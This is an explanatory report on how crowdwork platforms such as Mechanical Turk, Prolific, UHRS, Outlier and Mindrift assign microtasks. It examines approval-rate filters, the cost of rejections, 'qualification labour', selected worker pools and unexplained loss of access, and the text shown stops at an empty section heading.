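# How crowdwork platforms allocate tasks, and whether restricting tasks to selected workers is fair

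## How a microtask reaches a worker

Crowdwork is paid work that a company splits into small pieces and hands out over the internet to people using their own computers and phones. These pieces, called microtasks, include labelling an image, transcribing a recording, answering a survey and rating a chatbot's answer. Workers earn a set amount per piece, or sometimes per minute or hour. AI developers buy much of the work because they need labelled examples to train their models and human judgements of the models' output. Academics and market researchers buy it too.

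The client posts tasks and pays for them, and the worker does them, usually as an independent contractor with no promise of further work. The platform runs the website, keeps records on workers, passes on the client's payment and takes a fee. Mercor (2026), a platform that supplies specialists to AI developers, describes itself as a two-sided marketplace that bills the AI labs and pays the contractors. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the fee that Prolific, another platform, charges corporate clients at 42.8 per cent on top of what the worker receives.

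Crowdwork platforms usually have many more people signed up than they have work for. A task may go to whoever clicks first, to workers who meet a condition the client has set, or to workers the platform chooses through a process they can't see. Any judgement about fairness has to begin with who decides which workers can get a task, which differs between platforms.

### One labelling job, from order to payment

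Amazon Mechanical Turk was the platform that researchers studied most until it closed in September 2026. A shop that wanted ten thousand product photographs sorted into categories would turn them into "Human Intelligence Tasks", or HITs. The shop wrote the instructions and set the price, the time limit, the number of workers per task and any conditions those workers had to meet.

According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, workers then signed in, saw a list of the tasks they qualified for and clicked to accept one, which started a timer. If the time ran out, the site offered the task to other workers. If the worker submitted an answer, the site presented a similar task.

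The client then had 30 days to approve or reject the answer, and Amazon took no part in that decision. If the client did nothing, the answer counted as approved. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) repeat this standard rule for the last tasks on the site. Approval released the payment. A worker whose answer the client rejected could write to the client, though Amazon warned that some clients did not check their messages every day. A rejected answer earned no payment and lowered the worker's approval rate, the percentage of submitted tasks that clients had accepted. Later clients could use that rate to exclude the worker. Returning an unfinished task did not lower the rate.

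Amazon held a new worker's earnings for at least ten days from the first submission. After that, workers could schedule transfers every 3, 7, 14 or 30 days, to a US bank account or an Amazon gift card. Outside the United States, only some workers could choose the bank account.

The same order would start differently on Prolific, which began with academic surveys and now also sells to AI developers. According to *Studies*, Prolific's guide for programmers, the client drafts a "study" with its audience filters and cost, then publishes it. Prolific checks that the client has enough money, locks the amount and launches an algorithm to find suitable participants. Approval works more like it does on the other platform. Prolific leaves it to the client, who may reject careless work, such as a failed attention check. On both platforms, the client therefore has power over the worker both when filtering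 workers and when judging their work, and that judgment becomes part of the record that later filters can use.

### Open lists, filtered lists and direct assignment

The simplest way to distribute tasks is an open list, where everybody sees the task and the first to click gets it. Prolific's *How are studies distributed?* describes studies without filters this way. Prolific's *Why am I not seeing studies or study places available?* warns workers that the places may be gone by the time they click "Take part", even if the site showed free places seconds before. This arrangement presumably favours people who can watch a screen all day and who are awake when clients post, even though it excludes nobody.

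Even this list is not quite open. Prolific tells workers that those who have completed many studies recently may get fewer invitations for a while. In *How do I choose who takes my study?*, it tells clients that algorithms distribute access among eligible participants, who compete for places once they have access. This is hard to reconcile with its statement to workers that studies appear to all eligible participants. Prolific may limit only the invitations and not who sees the list, but its help pages do not make this clear.

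A filtered list shows or opens a task only to workers who meet stated conditions. The client usually chooses these conditions from the platform's menu. Prolific's menu has more than 300 items, including age, country and the number of studies a person has completed. The client can set both a minimum and a maximum for the number of studies. A maximum excludes experienced participants, which is useful to a psychologist who needs people new to an experiment.

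The client and the platform sometimes share the decision about who can do a task. On Mechanical Turk, a client could restrict a task to workers with "Masters" status, but Amazon decided who had that status. Amazon used statistical models to award the status to the workers who scored highest on approval rates, length of service, variety of work and other data. Workers could not apply for it.

On Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, the platform's own assessment matters more. Outlier used to rely on matching people to projects automatically. Outlier's *Your expertise, your choice* (2026) presents its Marketplace, a personal list of open projects, as a way to give contributors more choice, and most contributors now have access to it. However, Outlier shows them only the projects that match skills it has verified. They can take further screenings to unlock more projects, but they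 cannot see from their own screens how much work the screenings exclude them from.

Under direct assignment, the platform picks a worker and offers them the project instead of posting it on a list to browse. Handshake, a careers network whose Handshake AI business supplies people to AI labs, tells applicants that projects are "not self-serve" and that its team matches them on qualifications, experience and profile. The worker can fill in the profile, take the assessments and wait. Alignerr, the worker platform of the data company Labelbox, assigns projects by availability and interview performance, according to Arya, in *How do I start working on a project after onboarding?* Workers then receive a message with the details and pay rate, and decide whether to accept. Direct assignment spares workers the race for places, but those who hear nothing can't tell whether the work has run out or gone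 to others.

Platforms combine these methods. For a single Prolific study, the client can filter the workers, the platform's algorithm can then narrow the pool, and the places can go to the first of the remaining workers to claim them.

### When a vendor stands in between

Some large clients add a fourth party, the vendor. Microsoft runs its own microtask platform, the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS). Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Work in Egypt* that workers reach it through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen and OneForma, which handle registration, payment and support.

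Workers who reach UHRS through Clickworker must first qualify with that company. Clickworker's *How do I qualify for UHRS?* describes an assessment that workers can take only once. It starts with an English test, which has a pass mark of 80 per cent, followed by an introduction to UHRS and account setup. Speakers of some languages must also verify their native language, and everyone needs verified payment details. The job that leads to UHRS appears in a worker's Clickworker list only after these steps. Access lapses after eight hours, and workers must return through Clickworker to renew it, according to Clickworker's *How do I sign into UHRS?*

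UHRS has further restrictions that the vendor does not control. CrowdGen's *Complete tasks in the UHRS platform*, written for people who come through Appen, says that task owners set the filters and that CrowdGen does not design or control the tasks. The filters may cover a worker's quality on other tasks, number of tasks completed and location. Some tasks also require their own test or training. Hidden test questions measure accuracy, and a low score can block a worker from a task temporarily or permanently. A worker cannot easily start again through another vendor, because UHRS allows each person only one ID.

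Payment returns through the same chain. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that pay from UHRS stayed with Clickworker for 39 days before it moved to PayPal, and then did not reach a bank card until the start of the month.

This division of labour is awkward for a worker who loses access, because the vendor answers support messages but the decision may have come from a team at the client that the worker cannot identify. The problem is significant in Egypt, where UHRS was the most used platform in the survey by Raymond and colleagues, with 385 people who had worked on it. That figure probably overstates UHRS's share of the whole workforce, since the researchers recruited nearly half their respondents through Clickworker, one of the routes into UHRS.

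### The closure of Mechanical Turk and the platforms that remain

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005. It said the site had more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), this number came from product documentation, and Amazon did not disclose how many workers were still active at the end.

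Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped taking new clients on 30 July 2026. On 25 August Amazon announced that it would shut the site, and it did so on 30 September. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls that only a fraction of users saw the banner announcing the closure and that most of the workers she came across heard about it from one another. Kauffman had worked on the site full time and later organised with Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group. Amazon's email came two days after the announcement. The company gave no reason beyond an internal assessment, and TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported that it named no official replacement. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk's workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services that businesses had used to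 order labels and human review.

The work itself has moved to other firms, and had begun to do so well before the closure. Comparing their size is difficult because each counts something different:

- clickworker, now a subsidiary of the data company LXT, advertises more than eight million contributors. The figure does not show how many of them have worked recently.
- Mercor lists more than five million experts and says it pays out $4 million a day. It also refers to "tens of thousands" of professionals who are earning, which would be about two per cent of the network at most.
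- Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). noyb is a privacy group that has filed complaints against Scale AI. It names Meta, OpenAI and Google among the clients.
- Prolific counts people who have been active within the past 90 days, a far more useful measure. Osbourne (2026), in *What's New*, gave the number as over 245,000 in April, and a later edition of Prolific's *What's New* raised it to over 290,000.

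Work on Prolific appears to be spread thinly. Sinha (2025) reported in *Prolific in 2025* that participants spent over eight million hours on more than 380,000 studies and tasks that year. Sacra counts roughly 200,000 active participants, which would mean about 40 hours each, or less than an hour a week. The true average is probably lower, because more people take part over a year than are active at any one time. Sacra also reports a waiting list of more than two million.

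Appen, OneForma, Microworkers and Toloka also carry microtasks, and all four are among the 11 major platforms that Raymond and colleagues identified in Egypt. Academic clients are being directed to somewhat different platforms. CloudResearch sold researchers a toolkit for running studies on Mechanical Turk. It switched the toolkit off on the day of the closure and now directs them to its own platform, according to CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026). William & Mary's *Amazon MTurk Closure* says the university's researchers may use Prolific instead.

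### How far the older studies still apply

Most of the measured evidence on task allocation comes from Mechanical Turk, but several of its features are still in use on other platforms. Clients on Prolific accept or reject submissions and filter on a worker's history, and the owners of UHRS tasks filter on the quality and quantity of past work. Workers still rush to claim places in tasks. Clients can also still reserve work for people they know. Prolific supports allowlists of named participants, and Osbourne describes new tools for managing reusable participant groups. Studies of how approval records or reserved lists affected people on Mechanical Turk are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect on these platforms, but a poor guide to its size.

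Newer platforms do much more of their sorting before they admit workers. Amazon promised to answer a request for a worker account within three business days, and most of the sorting took place afterwards, task by task. Osbourne writes that Prolific puts participants through more than 50 checks before they see any studies, and Alignerr interviews applicants. A researcher who studies only the people admitted to such a platform will miss everyone it turned away. Masters status also has no exact equivalent on the newer platforms. The closest may be the group of over 13,000 Prolific participants who passed the company's assessment for AI evaluation, whereas Amazon's models selected Masters using their records across the site.

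The older evidence applies least well to platforms such as Handshake AI and Alignerr. On Mechanical Turk, researchers could observe workers choosing tasks from a list, but these platforms choose the tasks before workers see anything.

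## Qualification filters and the work needed to pass them

A qualification filter is a yes-or-no condition on a worker's profile. It compares a fact about the worker with a set value, for example by requiring an approval rate of at least 98 per cent. A worker who falls one point short fails just as one who falls fifty points short does, and a strong record elsewhere does not make up for it.

Clients on Mechanical Turk could choose how strictly a filter limited access to a task. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a guide for programmers, workers who didn't meet a filter could by default still find and preview the task but not accept it. Stricter settings also blocked the preview or removed the task from their search results. Workers had to pass every filter on a task. Prolific also requires this by default, but clients can choose to admit participants who meet any one of up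 to five filters. Participants on Prolific can't see which filters a client has used, so they can't tell which one excluded them from a study.

### What clients filter on

Two common filters are a worker's approval rate and number of approved tasks on the platform. Prolific's *Requirements object* lets clients set a minimum or maximum for either. CloudResearch's Connect platform also offers approval rate as a filter, but according to CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings*, it does not show participants their own rating.

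Location filters depend on the platform having accurate, current data. One worker quoted in Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) had moved from Virginia to California, but 16 months later Mechanical Turk still listed the worker in Virginia, so the worker could miss tasks for Californians. Prolific verifies participants' age and country of residence and keeps both up to date, but it relies on their own answers for most other facts, including the languages they speak.

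Some clients bar mobile devices, which shuts out people who only have a phone. One American complained about this in a survey of 606 crowdworkers in India and the United States, which Lutz describes in *Rich get richer, also in the platform economy*. An Indian worker had bought a faster internet connection because the old one was too slow for accepting good tasks. Lutz sees a "rich-get-richer effect" here, since workers who already earn more can buy the equipment that brings in better work.

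A client can also filter on a test score. On Mechanical Turk, the client could attach a test with an answer key, and the site would admit everyone who passed. Prolific's *Eligibility requirements* describes no direct equivalent and advises clients to run a first study as the test and invite those who pass to a second. Clients on Prolific can also screen people at the start of a study, but they must pay everyone they turn away at least £0.10 or $0.14, according to Prolific's *Finding the right participants*.

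Demographic filters favour people who disclose more about themselves. Prolific requires only age and country, but participants who leave the religion question blank will not get studies that filter on religion. Some of the answers are probably false. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed about 150 Mechanical Turk workers. Of these, 52 per cent said questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5 per cent said the same of gender. The survey covered personal questions in general, so it does not measure how many platform profiles are wrong.

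Clients often use several filters at once. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of AI models as judges of other models' answers, recruited people on Prolific with an approval rate of at least 99 per cent, fluent English and a bachelor's degree. Candidates then had to score more than 80 per cent on a ten-question test, and 21 people qualified. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) required an approval rate above 97 per cent, more than 5,000 approved tasks and a location in the United States.

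### What a rejection costs

When a task requires a high approval rate, workers need many approvals to make up for each rejection. A worker with 490 approvals and 10 rejections has an approval rate of 98 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, the worker needs 990 approvals, which means 500 more in a row, as many tasks as they have submitted so far.

A worker with R rejections needs R × t / (1 − t) approvals in total to reach an approval rate of t. For a 99 per cent threshold, that is 99 approvals for every rejection.

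| Rejections | Approvals needed for 95% | Approvals needed for 98% | Approvals needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 49 | 99 |
| 10 | 190 | 490 | 990 |
| 57 | 1,083 | 2,793 | 5,643 |
| 131 | 2,489 | 6,419 | 12,969 |

The threshold on Mechanical Turk may have been slightly easier to reach than this. Amazon's guide describes the approval rate as a whole number without explaining how it is rounded. If the site rounded to the nearest whole number, 98.5 per cent would have counted as 99, and the worker in the example would have needed 167 more approvals instead of 500.

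An undeserved rejection lowers a worker's approval rate as much as a deserved one. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 437 comments by Mechanical Turk workers and found that unfair rejections could come from badly designed tasks, unclear instructions, technical errors or malicious clients. One worker in Turkopticon's report had 57 tasks rejected by a single client, and their approval rate fell to 96 per cent. If those were the worker's only rejections, getting back to 99 per cent would have taken about 4,300 further approvals, which is close to the worker's own estimate of 5,000. A newcomer with eight rejections believed that reaching 99 per cent would take 7,000 or 8,000 approvals, but 792 would be enough.

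The best-documented case began on 19 August 2022, when a client called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 tasks at one cent each and rejected all the work. According to Turkopticon's *Newsletter 27* (2023), Amazon representatives acknowledged that the client had made a coding error and rejected the work unfairly. Some workers had their rejections reversed more than 40 days later, but most did not. Amazon eventually told Turkopticon that it could not make retroactive changes.

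One worker had lost only $1.31 and cared much more about the damage to their rating. At a cent per task, that is 131 rejections. Someone with 10,000 approvals and no other rejections would have dropped to 98.7 per cent and needed 2,969 more approvals to return to 99. Someone with 100,000 approvals would have stayed above 99.8 per cent. The same client error could therefore have kept a newer worker out of tasks that require 99 per cent for months, but barely affected a veteran.

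Turkopticon collects complaints, so its cases do not show how often this happened. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that clients had rejected 0.6 per cent of the roughly one million tasks with a known outcome. That average is low, but not far below the one per cent that a 99 per cent approval threshold allows. It may understate the problem, because workers who feared a rejection could return the task unfinished.

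Prolific limits the damage by preventing clients from rejecting submissions in bulk and capping rejections in each study, according to its *How do I reject or return a submission?* A client who wants to exceed the cap must send evidence to Prolific's support team. These rules would probably have stopped a mass rejection on the scale of AI Insights.

Prolific also calculates the approval rate more generously, using the upper bound of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the highest rate statistically plausible given the person's record. Someone with one rejection in ten submissions has a raw rate of 90 per cent but would count as 98 per cent or higher under the usual formulas for the interval. The adjustment shrinks as the record grows. The worker with 490 approvals and 10 rejections would count as about 99 per cent, so whether they passed a 99 per cent filter would depend on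 the exact formula.

Rejections on Prolific lower a participant's internal score, and too many lead to removal from the site. Prolific's *Submissions guide* also lists acceptance rate among the factors the platform's algorithm uses to prioritise participants, so a rejection can reduce someone's access even to studies without an approval filter.

### Qualification labour

Workers can pass a filter on the number of approved tasks only by doing that many tasks. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) introduced the term "qualification labour" for the low-paid work people do to build the record that better-paid tasks require. He argued that researchers who pay well but require thousands of earlier tasks rely on work that somebody else underpaid.

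To estimate the size of the burden, Kummerfeld first had to find out which threshold clients typically used. Researchers rarely reported it, so he pieced together an answer from other sources:

- Mechanical Turk's website offered clients six preset values, from 50 to 10,000 approved tasks.
- Of four posts on Amazon's own blog that mentioned the filter, three used 5,000 and one used 10,000.
- A pinned thread on a workers' forum told newcomers that most better-paying clients required 1,000, 5,000 or more than 10,000 approved tasks.
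- Guides, blogs and a university lecture mostly recommended between 1,000 and 10,000.
- Three recent computer science papers used 1,000, while advice for researchers in other fields suggested 100.

Kummerfeld concluded that practices varied but that thresholds of 5,000 or more were common. This is a reasonable reading of the advice clients were getting, but none of these sources counted tasks, so we can't tell from them what share of tasks had such a threshold.

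He then looked for how long workers took to reach 5,000 approvals. Reddit posts reported times ranging from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months across four threads. This evidence is weak because people who post about a milestone are unlikely to be typical. In the title of one of the four threads, a worker reported earning more than $1,100 and getting 5,000 approvals in their first month.

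Kummerfeld's abstract describes the result as about 2.25 months of "full time effort", but his calculation assumes 20 hours of work a week. That gives almost 200 hours, or about five weeks at 40 hours a week. The paper's figure of 140 seconds per task comes from dividing those hours by 5,000, so it does not independently support the estimate.

Data from Hara and colleagues allow a rough independent check. Workers in that study spent an average of 117 seconds on each task they submitted, so 5,000 tasks would take about 162 hours. Including the time they spent on tasks they returned without pay raises the total to about 238 hours, though some of that time was probably idle. Kummerfeld's estimate of 200 hours lies between the two, so it seems about right for an average worker despite its weak sources. A newcomer who picked very short tasks could have finished much sooner.

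Passing the filter takes two hundred hours, but not all of that time is wasted. Workers would have done some of this work anyway, such as one-cent tasks they took because nothing else was available, and they presumably learn something from their first few thousand tasks.

### Whether filtered tasks pay better

Kummerfeld's argument depends on workers who pass the threshold having access to better pay. He cites Hara and colleagues for the claim that 19 per cent of tasks filtered workers by how many approved tasks they had, and that these tasks paid a median of $4.14 an hour, against $2.54 across all tasks.

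The numbers match those in the original study by Hara and colleagues, which used a browser extension to log the work of 2,676 volunteers between 2014 and 2017. The 19 per cent is a share of the tasks these workers took on, which may differ from the share of tasks that clients posted. The $2.54 is the median hourly wage across tasks, although Kummerfeld presents it as what workers earn. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour.

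The original also gives the pay for other filters:

| Condition on the task | Tasks recorded | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,760,107 | $2.45 |
| Any filter | 1,711,473 | $2.63 |
| Approval rate | 1,309,320 | $2.30 |
| Location | 937,701 | $3.10 |
| Number of approved tasks | 647,831 | $4.14 |

A task could have several filters, so the last three rows overlap. Filters as a whole made little difference to pay, and tasks with an approval-rate filter paid slightly less than tasks with no filter. Only some filters, including the number of approved tasks, went with higher pay.

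Even there, something other than the filter may explain the gap. Pay varied widely by type of task, with a median of $1.13 an hour for image transcription and $10.30 for video evaluation. If clients with better-paid types of task were also more likely to require experience, the gap would appear even if the filter had no effect on pay. Experienced workers may also work faster, and so earn more per hour at the same price per task. High pay could also lead clients to filter, since Huang and colleagues report that very high pay attracts spammers.

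Kummerfeld's complaint still holds despite most of this. A newcomer who can't reach the better-paid tasks is worse off whether or not the filter is why they pay more. The possible difference in speed is a bigger problem for the complaint, because a slower newcomer with access to the same tasks would earn less than $4.14 an hour.

### What the worker loses

The cost to a worker depends on the wage used for comparison. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 200 hours of work would pay $1,450. Mechanical Turk workers were contractors with no legal right to that wage, but many researchers use it as a minimum for fair pay. At the median worker's $1.77 an hour, 200 hours would pay $354, about $1,100 less. At the median task's $2.54 an hour, the shortfall would be about $940. Compared with Prolific's current minimum of $8 an hour, the shortfalls would be about $1,250 and $1,090.

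The filter on approved tasks accounts for only part of this amount. The rest seems to come from low pay across Mechanical Turk, where most work paid badly, including most of the work behind filters. If a newcomer could have earned $4.14 an hour instead of $2.54 from the start, they would have gained $320 over 200 hours, and even that is probably too high for the reasons above. The filter therefore seems to have cost a typical newcomer a few hundred dollars at most.

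For some workers, this was still a lot of money. They might also have to give up part of it again, since workers whose approval rate fell after a mass rejection often had to go back to the worst-paid tasks to rebuild it. The worker with 57 rejections would need about 167 hours to get the required 4,300 approvals at Kummerfeld's 140 seconds a task.

### The cold-start problem

Newcomers can't get work without a record, which they can build only by working. The severity of this cold-start problem depends on the filter. On Mechanical Turk, filtering by approval rate did not cause it, because the site set every worker's rate at 100 per cent until they had submitted 100 tasks. Amazon explained that a single rejection would otherwise distort a short record. It advised clients who wanted to exclude beginners to filter on the number of approved tasks as well.

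The grace period only postponed the damage from early rejections. A newcomer with eight rejections in the first 100 submissions would have dropped from 100 to 92 per cent as soon as the real approval rate took effect.

Newcomers on Mechanical Turk could always find tasks, since about half of those that Hara and colleagues recorded had no filter, but they lacked access to the better work. Kummerfeld cites a finding by El Maarry and colleagues that 80 per cent of the tasks available to new workers paid less than ten cents. The pinned forum thread advised people to focus on approval milestones instead of money for their first 1,000 tasks.

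A client's own test could let newcomers prove themselves without a long record, but some clients required both. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) paid workers $2 for a reading test of eight to ten minutes, plus $1 for passing. Only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98 per cent approval rate could take it. Of the 400 who did, 249 passed. *Possible Stories* (2022) cited Kummerfeld and opened its test to any worker on the site.

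Prolific is easier on newcomers in some respects. Its confidence interval protects workers with short records, and a filter that caps the number of earlier studies reserves some work for them. Damer (2016) announced this filter in *New prescreening filter naive vs experienced participants*, using the example of a client looking for people who had completed fewer than ten studies.

For AI work, however, Prolific also has a filter that newcomers can't pass right away. According to Prolific's *AI taskers*, participants who have passed the company's assessment for AI evaluation get access to extra studies that typically pay more, but nobody can apply to take it. Prolific invites participants with high approval rates and strong performance in past studies, so even a newcomer who would pass must first build a record on other work.

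Professionals can qualify for tasks in another way. According to Prolific's *Domain Experts*, the company invites people who seem to fit a field in demand and may check a document such as a medical licence or set a short skills test. It recommends that clients pay these experts $30 to $100 an hour. A doctor can therefore rely on a qualification from outside the platform instead of building a record on it, as workers without one must.

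## Selected pools and closed projects

A selected pool is a list of names, and workers join it only when a client, a platform or a third party adds them. A qualification filter, by contrast, admits anyone who meets its condition, even if the client has never heard of them. A newcomer whose record exactly matches that of someone who already has access would pass a filter at once, but couldn't join a pool until someone added their name.

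A worker who needs 500 more approvals to pass a filter has a lot of work ahead but knows how much, while a worker outside a pool may have no such target.

### How pools are formed

The best-known pool on Mechanical Turk was the group of workers with Masters status. Clients could use the status to filter workers, but Amazon decided who received it and never fully explained how. It did not publish a passing score or the weight its models gave to each kind of data. Because the status went to the highest scorers, workers who did good work might still have missed out if others scored higher. Amazon could also revoke the status if a worker's performance declined, and the worker could regain it only by waiting for the models to select them again.

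Third parties also vet workers. CloudResearch kept a list of Mechanical Turk workers who had passed its checks, and researchers could limit their studies to that list. Some people now reach Outlier through outside firms. One of them, EBIT, takes recruits through account activation and tutorials, then treats their first three tasks as an assessment. Anyone who fails is disqualified. Another firm, Terminal, advises recruits in its *Outlier FAQs* to finish onboarding promptly because projects can fill quickly.

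Clients can choose their own smaller pool from the workers a platform has already selected. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers collect human feedback, reports that for a study published in 2022, Anthropic mainly hired workers in the United States who were on Amazon's Masters list, then selected the most prolific. Anthropic's researchers said they did not filter workers on direct measures of label quality.

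A trial task can create either a filter or a pool. The experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) began with an image-labelling job for freelancers from the marketplace Upwork. The instructions said the job would identify "top performers" to invite back at higher pay. This creates a pool, because a worker who does well may still not be invited back if others do better. *SLVMBench* (2026), a project to test AI models on video, gave every annotator three hours of training and a pilot task with a pass mark. Ninety per cent passed the first time. The project retrained and retested the others, and removed those who failed repeatedly. The pilot was a filter, although only people already on the project could take it.

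Several platforms that supply workers to AI developers invite workers to projects. Alignerr says its project managers review accounts and match people to upcoming work, while everyone else may sit on a general waiting list. Workers who pass such a platform's checks enter its general pool, but they can earn money only once they also join the pool working on a particular project.

### Cases that are hard to classify

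Suppose a client asks for Welsh-speaking cardiologists in Wales who have completed at least 500 studies, and only three people on the platform qualify. This is still a filter, because a fourth cardiologist who meets the conditions can join without anyone's permission. But if the client started with three names, looked for conditions that only those people met, and would change the conditions if anyone else qualified, the filter is in practice a pool. The platform settings could look identical in both cases, so an outsider would need to know how the client chose them and whether they changed.

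If a project accepts everyone who applies in its first week and then never admits anyone again, its workers become a selected pool when the list closes, even though nobody has judged them. An equally good worker who arrives in the second week can't get in, however much they improve. Mechanical Turk closed to new clients in the same way during its last two months, while existing clients kept their access. Prolific's waiting list raises a similar problem for workers, since anyone can sign up but the company decides when to admit them.

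### From sign-up to a first project

Outlier says applicants need a CV, a LinkedIn profile, and an ID and mobile phone from the country where they live. It says its software extracts skills from the CV, compares them with the LinkedIn profile and may check technical skills against sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. Applicants choose the skills they want to offer and prove them in short video assessments. The company Persona checks their identity.

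In August 2025, the engineer who built this system said it took workers 30 to 60 minutes of active work and gave them access to projects within two days. Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* now gives 30 to 90 minutes for general onboarding. Workers must then read a project's guidelines and pass its assessment before doing paid tasks. The engineer also described a "performance snowball effect", in which early success leads to a higher ranking and access to premium projects. Two people with the same skills could therefore end up with very different work if one had a bad first project.

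DataAnnotation, another AI-training platform, relies on a starter assessment that applicants can take only once. It takes about an hour, or up to two for specialist fields. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, DataAnnotation promises to email applicants within a few days to say whether they passed. But it also says there that people who haven't heard back are probably still under review or have not been accepted, so someone who failed may never find out.

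Other companies check identity later. In Turing's *Project Onboarding*, the company asks for ID and a signed agreement only after selecting someone for a project. This at least spares people the paperwork if there is no project for them.

Getting into a project does not make the work secure. Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, which Longreads summarised. A Chinese version, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), describes a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She had an interview with Mercor's AI and received an offer several weeks later. To accept it, she had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. She joined a few hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and criteria for judging the answers.

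Two days after Katya started, the project paused. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was over. She had planned to use the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor then offered her another project on a Sunday evening. She accepted, joined an introductory call 45 minutes after signing, and worked until she had to sleep.

Mercor has closed much larger projects too. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that the company had told thousands of contractors that their project for Meta was ending because of "project scope changes". Contractors said that Mercor then offered them similar work at lower pay.

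### What an empty queue means

Workers often pass all the checks and then find no tasks available. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) investigated Mindrift, a platform owned by the data company Toloka. Many Mindrift workers said they had waited weeks or months for tasks after onboarding. Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, so they earned nothing while they waited.

Mindrift explains that AI companies order specific data and that a project closes once they have enough. Workers qualify for individual projects, and a project with many qualified people runs out of tasks faster. Someone who qualifies for only one project may have no tasks for weeks while others are busy. Mindrift also has "all-access" tasks open to everyone on the platform.

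Mindrift says that quiet periods are generally not a sign of poor work and that it would tell workers about quality problems directly. But it also warns on the same page that poor submissions and many rejections can lead to fewer projects. A worker with no projects can't tell which explanation applies. This is especially hard to tell on Neevo, a data-labelling platform. Its *Why are there "No available tasks" in the job?* lists three reasons for the same message, including that Neevo has blocked the worker from the job.

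EBIT lists further causes on Outlier, including failed identity checks and limits on new workers. HumanSignal, which runs labelling projects, sometimes pauses people's work to review it, according to its *Project statuses explained*. Its workers at least see different messages when a project is paused and when all the tasks are done.

| Reason a worker has no tasks | Documented by | Has someone judged the worker's performance? |
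|---|---|---|
| No open project matches their qualifications | Mindrift | No |
| Workers have completed all the tasks | Neevo, HumanSignal | No |
| They have reached the limit for the job | Neevo | No |
| They are new and their work awaits review | EBIT | Not yet |
| They failed an exam | EBIT | Yes |
| The platform blocked them from the job | Neevo | Yes |
| Poor past work cost them access to projects | DataAnnotation | Yes |

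Workers try to infer the rest. Tasneem, a South African on Mindrift, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that she mostly saw the same few names getting tasks. This could be favouritism, but those people might also be faster or qualify for more projects. For one project, workers had to post elephant emojis to show interest, and she said that slow responders missed out. When Mindrift celebrated reaching 10,000 members on its Discord server, she concluded that her chances had fallen. Mindrift's own explanation partly supports her, since more qualified people on a project means fewer tasks for each, but not all 10,000 members would have qualified for the same projects.

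People also disagree about why the pools are so large. Pulitzer Center counted more than 5,770 Mindrift job advertisements in about four months of 2025, with only 238 different titles. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this work, thinks such recruitment is partly a signal to investors. Mindrift says it needs many people because most work only a few hours a week. Both explanations could be true. Keeping idle workers on a list costs little when they earn only from completed tasks, so a platform has good reason to recruit more people than it needs. The investigation shows that the pool was large and many people had no work, but its evidence on the company's motives is mostly expert opinion.

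In *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) found similar uncertainty among 34 platform workers and others involved in the industry in Bangladesh. Participants said algorithms made them less visible after a period of inactivity or a drop in ratings. Some took dozens of low-paid jobs to become more visible. Most used Upwork or Fiverr, where freelancers advertise their services, while ten used CrowdGen and six used Toloka. The study is therefore better evidence of what workers believe than of how microtask platforms rank them. But workers who act on these beliefs can lose time and money even if the beliefs are wrong.

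### Losing access

iMerit, which runs a programme of expert workers for AI training, has separate procedures for removing a worker from a project and for terminating all their work with the company. Under its *Project Release and Termination*, a project manager who removes someone from a project usually explains the decision on a video call and confirms it in writing, and the worker may still get other projects. Termination typically follows serious misconduct such as plagiarism, and iMerit promises to give clear reasons.

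Platforms don't always explain why they block a worker. A Nigerian worker called Blessing spent nearly three months on Mindrift's tests and waited another month for work. According to the Pulitzer Center, Mindrift blocked her account within six months of her joining and told her she had broken a rule. She asked which rule but never heard back. She also never received the roughly $140 in her account.

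Some removals have a known cause. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors lost their work because they used AI to do it. Other workers lose one project after another. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads (2026), was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible" when projects change.

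Workers can also lose the tasks that made a platform worthwhile without losing their accounts. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes a Venezuelan family that labelled images on the platforms Hive and Remotasks. In December 2020, the family found a better-paid type of task on Hive and earned $20 in a day, its best result. That task later disappeared, and Remotasks ended its hourly pay programme. By the summer of 2021, the family was earning less than $5 a week on Hive, where the minimum withdrawal was $5.

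### How often workers wait or lose access

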